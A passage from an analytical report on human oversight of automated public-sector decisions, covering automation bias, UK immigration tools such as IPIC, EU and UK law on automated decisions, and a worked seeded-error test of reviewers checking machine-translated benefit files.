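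Other employment services show parts of the same pattern. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024), a draft review of nine studies, quotes research from Rotterdam in which staff had to search files by hand for information about jobseekers and did not always have time because of high caseloads. Staff who have the information may still not use it as the office hopes. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave caseworkers predictions of how long jobseekers would remain unemployed. The researchers hoped that caseworkers would put more effort into those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

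### Blame and the power to change a decision

The EDPS notes that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let R be the blame she expects for rejecting a correct recommendation, and A the blame for accepting a wrong one. If she cares only about blame, she rejects when

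q × A > (1 − q) × R

which is the same as q > R / (R + A).

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly rejecting one, she rejects it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly rejecting one brings five times as much blame, she has to be more than 83% sure that it is wrong. She would then let a refusal stand even if she were 75% sure it was wrong, so the office's incentives can leave an error uncorrected after she has detected it.

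Even a reviewer with the courage to object cannot correct an error without the authority to do so. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Members of Ofqual's external advisory group could give advice, but they could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, even if they saw what was wrong.

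Reviewers' authority can also be too narrow. The UK Home Office uses the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool in its three-monthly reviews of whether a migrant on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The campaign organisation Privacy International states in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device that isn't attached to the body. Reviewers have no option in the tool to end tracking altogether, even if they conclude that the person doesn't need it.

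### IPIC and the cost of disagreeing

The Home Office uses a related tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), more widely in immigration enforcement. It applies predefined "business rules" to people's records to recommend action and rank cases for officials. The recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure and denial of services, among other things. Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. The Home Office withheld details of the recommendations, arguing that migrants could use them to manipulate the system.

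Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports, based on disclosed documents, that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International argues that both differences push officials towards accepting, especially when they have targets and backlogs.

The first feature makes disagreeing with a recommendation take longer than accepting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official has 420 working minutes a day and spends nine minutes checking each case. Accepting the recommendation takes one more minute, while rejecting it and writing the reasons takes eleven, so she spends 10 minutes on an accepted case and 20 on a rejected one.

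| Daily target | Minutes needed to accept everything | Minutes left | Rejections that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases | 300 | 120 | 12 |
| 35 cases | 350 | 70 | 7 |
| 40 cases | 400 | 20 | 2 |

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer with a target of 40 cases a day receives four wrong ones. Even if she notices all four, she can reject only two and still meet the target. She could find the 20 minutes needed to reject the other two by spending half a minute less on each check, but then she would probably notice fewer errors. A target that penalises reviewers for acting on errors can therefore also make them less likely to notice errors.

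An office has good reasons to ask officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation. Writing an explanation may stop them from rejecting one on a whim, and it can alert the office to a fault in the software. The Home Office could require reasons for acceptances too. If every decision took five minutes to record, accepting would no longer be quicker than rejecting, but an official could complete only 30 cases a day and might soon paste the same sentence into all of them.

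The effect of the second feature, a longer period for reversing a rejection than an acceptance, is less obvious. An official who accepts in haste and has doubts later may be too late to change her decision. But some officials might reject more readily if they know they can still change their minds.

The documents show that the incentive exists, but not how many officials noticed an error and accepted it anyway. Measuring that would require comparing what officials believed with what they entered. The risk is serious because the underlying records can be wrong. Privacy International points out that thousands of people in the immigration system have been listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. The people concerned were not told about IPIC, so they could not warn officials about errors.

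On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained about both tools to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. It argues that the reviews are inadequate and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with the tools, or at least to make the processing lawful. These are an opponent's claims, which a regulator has to test. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no decision.

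### Fixed quotas and translated files

Time pressure probably does the most harm in files that take longest to check, including those in a language the reviewer can't read. This is an inference from the evidence on workload and translation, as no published study appears to have measured how a quota affects translated cases.

This could happen in the city office described earlier, which decides housing benefit claims in Dutch. The figures are again invented. A reviewer has 420 minutes to complete 30 files. Twenty-four are entirely in Dutch and take 12 minutes each to check properly. The other six contain machine-translated letters and take 30 minutes each, because he spends an extra 18 minutes on the phone with an interpreter who reads the originals. Checking all 30 files properly would take 468 minutes, 48 more than he has.

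The easiest way for the reviewer to save time is to skip the interpreter. Doing so for three of the six translated files saves him 54 minutes, and he meets the quota. Suppose a proper check catches 60% of wrong decisions and reading only the translation catches 20%. He then catches 60% of the wrong decisions in the Dutch files but only 40% in the translated ones. The people who wrote in Tigrinya get a less reliable review, even though he isn't hostile to anyone and spends more time on average on the translated files than on the others.

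A useful explanation would reduce the difference. If it names the payments in question and the right page of the letter, he can ask the interpreter about only that passage. If this takes six minutes instead of 18, he can check all 30 files in 396 minutes.

He also needs time to act on the errors he finds. If each rejection takes ten extra minutes to write up, he can write up only two in the remaining 24 minutes. On a day with four errors, he would face the same choice as the immigration official, and he might well let the doubtful ones stand. These are likely to include cases where his only evidence of an error is what an interpreter told him by telephone.

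Real reviewers may behave differently. Some will take extra care with a translated file, work late, or reject it out of suspicion, which would increase the number of false alarms. The office could adjust the quota, for example by counting a translated file as two and a half ordinary ones because it takes that much longer. With a target of 35 ordinary files a day, the reviewer could then check every file properly, although he would need more time for rejections. An office that counts every file as one would see 30 completed files a day, whether or not he had called the interpreter.

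## Official requirements and ways to test a review process

EU and UK rules call for reviewers with real authority and competence, but they set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and barely address which languages reviewers must read. An office may comply with these rules even if it sets its reviewers an impossible quota, so it has to test reviewers to find out whether they catch errors.

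### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

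Article 22 may not apply if a person reviews the decision before it takes effect, so it matters what counts as a review. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) reports that the EU data protection authorities' guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers information other than the software's output. A lawyer could argue that the housing reviewer has not considered the woman's letter if he can't read it. But the guidelines set no language requirement, and Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for reviewers.

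The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records a fine under Articles 22 and 13. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that between 2020 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and that the regulator found the drivers had too little information and too little chance to object. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions. The case doesn't settle how well those people must perform.

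The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many used in benefits, asylum, employment and policing. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the software supplier, to supply instructions that the office can understand and to make the output interpretable. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the public office, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

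None of these three articles applied yet in December 2026. An amending regulation had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

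The UK loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected, let them respond, and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Asylum claims often depend on such data, so it still matters there whether a caseworker's involvement is meaningful.

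The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the draft advises employers to assess human involvement thoroughly and be cautious about letting software make final decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator planned to issue final guidance in summer 2026. It adds that courts will have to take a statutory code into account, but that the code was not expected to take effect until 2027. On 9 November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* still described the code as forthcoming.

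| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it says about language |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to listed uses from 2 December 2027 | A recital asks for instructions in a language the office easily understands |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same date | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same date | Nothing explicit, though "competence" could include languages |
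| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Nothing |

The only mention of language concerns the manual. A Dutch office could receive instructions in perfect Dutch for software whose decisions depend on letters in Tigrinya. The word "competence" in Article 26 is broader, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that a person who can't read the decisive document is not competent to review that case without help. No court can have ruled on this, because the article does not yet apply.

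### What a duty to be aware of automation bias can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty reaches the right people, because it applies to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. The office controls workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to automation bias. They argue that Article 26, read together with Article 14, should require offices to deal with the causes they control.

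Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't satisfy Article 14 just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They expect enforcement to be difficult, since one wrongly accepted decision doesn't prove bias and re-enacting a review process as an experiment would be slow and costly. In court, the most likely evidence would be an expert's opinion, based for example on the instructions given to reviewers and time stamps showing how long they spent on each case.

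Warnings can also make reviewers too suspicious. A provider worried about a fine might design the system to make reviewers doubt everything, which would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act seems to tolerate false alarms more readily than wrongly following the software.

Article 14 doesn't apply if a provider assesses its own product and concludes that it is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. This is true even if reviewers defer to the software in practice.

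At best, the duty would lead providers and offices to change the conditions that produce automation bias and to keep records that let others check the result. Awareness alone can help a reviewer who neglects available evidence, but it can't help the housing reviewer understand the Tigrinya letter.

### The Supervisor's paper and checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines assumptions that make human review look safer than it is. One is that software will pass unusual cases to a person, which it can't do unless someone has built in a way to recognise them. Another is that reviewers will correct unfair recommendations. The paper cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow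 fair recommendations than unfair ones.

The paper also warns against using reviewers to justify defective software. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says offices should treat the system as fully automatic and design safeguards accordingly. It calls for standard measures of how well oversight detects and corrects errors.

In May 2026, the EDPS followed this up with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a test of legal compliance and does not bind a city office. Four of its items directly concern error detection, and the table applies them to the housing claim.

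| Checklist item | How it could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language reasons | The reviewer learns that the software counted €1,200 as earnings | He still can't read the letter that calls the money a loan |
| Confidence scores | He can look harder at doubtful cases | The software may be very confident about a mistranslated sentence |
| Error-detection rate and override frequency | Managers see whether reviewers find errors | Staff could improve both figures by rejecting more correct decisions |
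| Planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | The office knows which decisions are wrong | The results may hide differences between languages |

The checklist also covers workload limits, authority to stop the system, and occasional tests of how staff decide without the software. But no item covers whether the reviewer can read the language of the file, so an office could meet every item while its reviewers depended on unchecked translations. The simplest fix is to use the item on expertise, under which an office keeps an up-to-date list of the skills each role needs. The office could add the languages in its case files to that list, along with access to interpreters for any languages its reviewers don't read.

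The EDPS also suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In its 2025 paper, it notes that such audits usually happen after the decision has taken effect and may miss groups for whom the software works badly. A random tenth of all files might include only a few in Tigrinya, so an office would have to sample those more heavily.

### Whether oversight rules protect people or bad software

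In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. His first objection is that research mostly shows people failing at the oversight these documents assign them. For example, police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

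Green's second objection is that if reviewers can't reliably stop errors, a rule that allows software as long as someone reviews it makes flawed software look acceptable. His best example is a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in criminal sentencing. The state's Supreme Court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it because judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to deserve that influence.

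Review rules also make it easy to blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it.

Green would require an agency to take two steps before using an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification and obtain public approval. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency could not use the algorithm, even with a human reviewer.

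Levitina accepts that reviewers may fail or add their own biases, but she would keep human review and regulate its quality. Under her proposal, offices would set qualifications and performance standards for reviewers, and include reviewers' performance in the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires. The experiments on explanations and translation aids offer some support for this, since people detected more errors when they had something useful to check. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County also corrected some bad scores, as Green acknowledges.

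The two positions differ most over how far better conditions can help. Green accepts that training and design might improve review, but points out that agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. He also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. His argument is stronger for predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, than for a housing claim that a reviewer can check against documents.

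Green's evidence that review rules legitimise bad software comes largely from court reasoning and agencies' public statements. It shows that officials use human review as a defence, but not how many systems they would have rejected without it. Dropping human review would not solve the problem, and Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to software alone. Requiring evidence before deployment is useful whether or not review rules legitimise bad software, because an office that trusts its reviewers should be able to show which errors they catch.

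### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded-error test provides that evidence by giving reviewers decisions that the office already knows to be right or wrong. The city office could use one to check whether its reviewers catch fewer errors in machine-translated Tigrinya files than in Dutch ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. The office chooses errors that can occur in both languages, such as a yearly total recorded as a monthly wage, a loan counted as earnings, or an overlooked document. Mistranslations occur only in translated files, so the office puts them in a separate batch with separate results. Otherwise the translated files would contain an extra kind of error, and the comparison would be unfair.
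2. It writes each test case in a Dutch and a Tigrinya version, and runs the Tigrinya through its usual translation software. No reviewer sees both versions of a case.
3. It gives half the cases in each language a specific explanation with a page reference, and the other half a general one. With three error types and two explanation formats, 14 errors in each combination make 84 per language.
4. It adds 168 correct decisions per language that look much like the wrong ones, so that it can also measure false alarms.
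5. A qualified Tigrinya speaker who knows the benefit rules checks that every planted error is visible in the original and that every correct case really is correct.
6. The office feeds the cases into the normal queue in random order over several months. It records each decision and the reason, since a reviewer may reject a wrong refusal without having found the actual error.
7. It calculates the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each language and explanation format.
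8. A qualified speaker rechecks a random sample of real decisions that reviewers accepted, without seeing the reviewers' notes.

The number of errors depends on how small a difference the office wants to detect. To distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 60%, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs n seeded errors per language:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.2²

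The result is just over 81, so the office needs about 82 errors (84 divides more evenly between the combinations). To distinguish 80% from 70%, it would need about 294. The formula assumes independent cases, so the office needs more errors if each reviewer judges several. For example, if eight reviewers each judged about ten errors per language and the correlation between one person's answers was 0.05, the 82 would rise to roughly 119. Having the same people review both languages would offset part of this increase.

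The results might look like this:

| Files and explanation | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, specific | 36 of 42 (86%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Dutch, general | 31 of 42 (74%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Translated, specific | 31 of 42 (74%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Translated, general | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |

The overall hit rate is 80% for Dutch files and 60% for translated ones, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The false-alarm rates are the same, so the reviewers are worse at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones in translated files, not just more reluctant to reject. The gap between languages is 12 points with specific explanations and 29 points with general ones, but in a test this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

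The final recheck covers real errors, which may differ from the planted ones. Suppose the speaker examines 200 accepted decisions in translated files and finds 12 wrong, or 6%. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this implies that about 13% of the software's decisions in such files were wrong before review. This estimate is rough because, with a sample of 200, the true share of accepted decisions that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

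### What a test costs

The test uses 252 cases, each in a Dutch and a translated version, for a total of 504 files. If each case takes two hours to write, translate and check, preparation would take 504 hours. Reviewing would take about 176 hours, at 12 minutes per Dutch file and 30 per translated file. Rechecking 200 real decisions at half an hour each would add 100 hours, bringing the total to about 780 hours, or 111 working days of seven hours. The separate batch of mistranslations would take additional time.

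The office could instead look for real errors by having qualified people recheck a random sample of all automated decisions. If one decision in ten is wrong, the office would need to recheck about 820 files per language to find 82 errors. At the same speeds, that takes 574 hours, which is less than the 680 hours for the seeded part of the test. If only one decision in fifty is wrong, rechecking takes 2,870 hours. Seeding is therefore worthwhile mainly when errors are rare, or when the office wants to test a particular kind of error.

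A small authority may not be able to afford either. Several cities that use the same software could share a set of test cases, although they would have to adapt them to local rules. Testing the software before it goes into use is also cheaper than discovering the problem later, and only this kind of test could meet Green's demand.

### Keeping test cases away from real people

The safest test cases use invented people. If the office planted an error in a real claim and the reviewer missed it, the claimant could lose her rent money. Even if the office caught the error in time, her decision might be delayed.

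If test cases use invented claimants, the system has to mark them where reviewers can't see it and block every letter, payment and register entry that would normally follow. A careful reviewer may telephone the claimant's employer or look her up in the population register, so the office needs a dummy register entry and someone to answer the call. Otherwise the office would penalise the reviewers who check most thoroughly. The office also has to count test cases towards the daily quota, because reviewers would otherwise have less time for real cases.

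The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this doesn't harm individuals or reviewers' performance. An office that can't guarantee this with its live system can run the test on a separate copy that isn't connected to payments or letters. However, reviewers will then know they are taking a test.

### Reviewers who recognise the test

The EDPS describes a precedent from airport security called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional weapons or explosives into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they noticed. This keeps them alert and helps them learn. But it is easier to fake a convincing X-ray image than a person's bank statements, letters and history with the housing office.

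Reviewers may recognise test files because the claimants have no earlier correspondence, or because six letters in Tigrinya all sound like the same writer. Suppose they recognise a quarter of the translated test files and catch 95% of the errors in those, but only 60% in the rest. The measured hit rate would be 69%. If they recognised none of the Dutch test files and caught 80% of the errors there, the test would show a gap of 11 points between the languages when the real gap is 20.

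The office can tell staff that tests take place without saying when, and afterwards ask them which files they suspected. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful. This is welcome if testing continues, but a single announced test would measure only how they work when they expect to be tested. Staff also need to know how the results will be used. With forty reviewers, each would see only about two planted errors per language, too few to judge anyone individually. If the office used the scores for discipline, reviewers would have good reason to look for test files and warn their colleagues.
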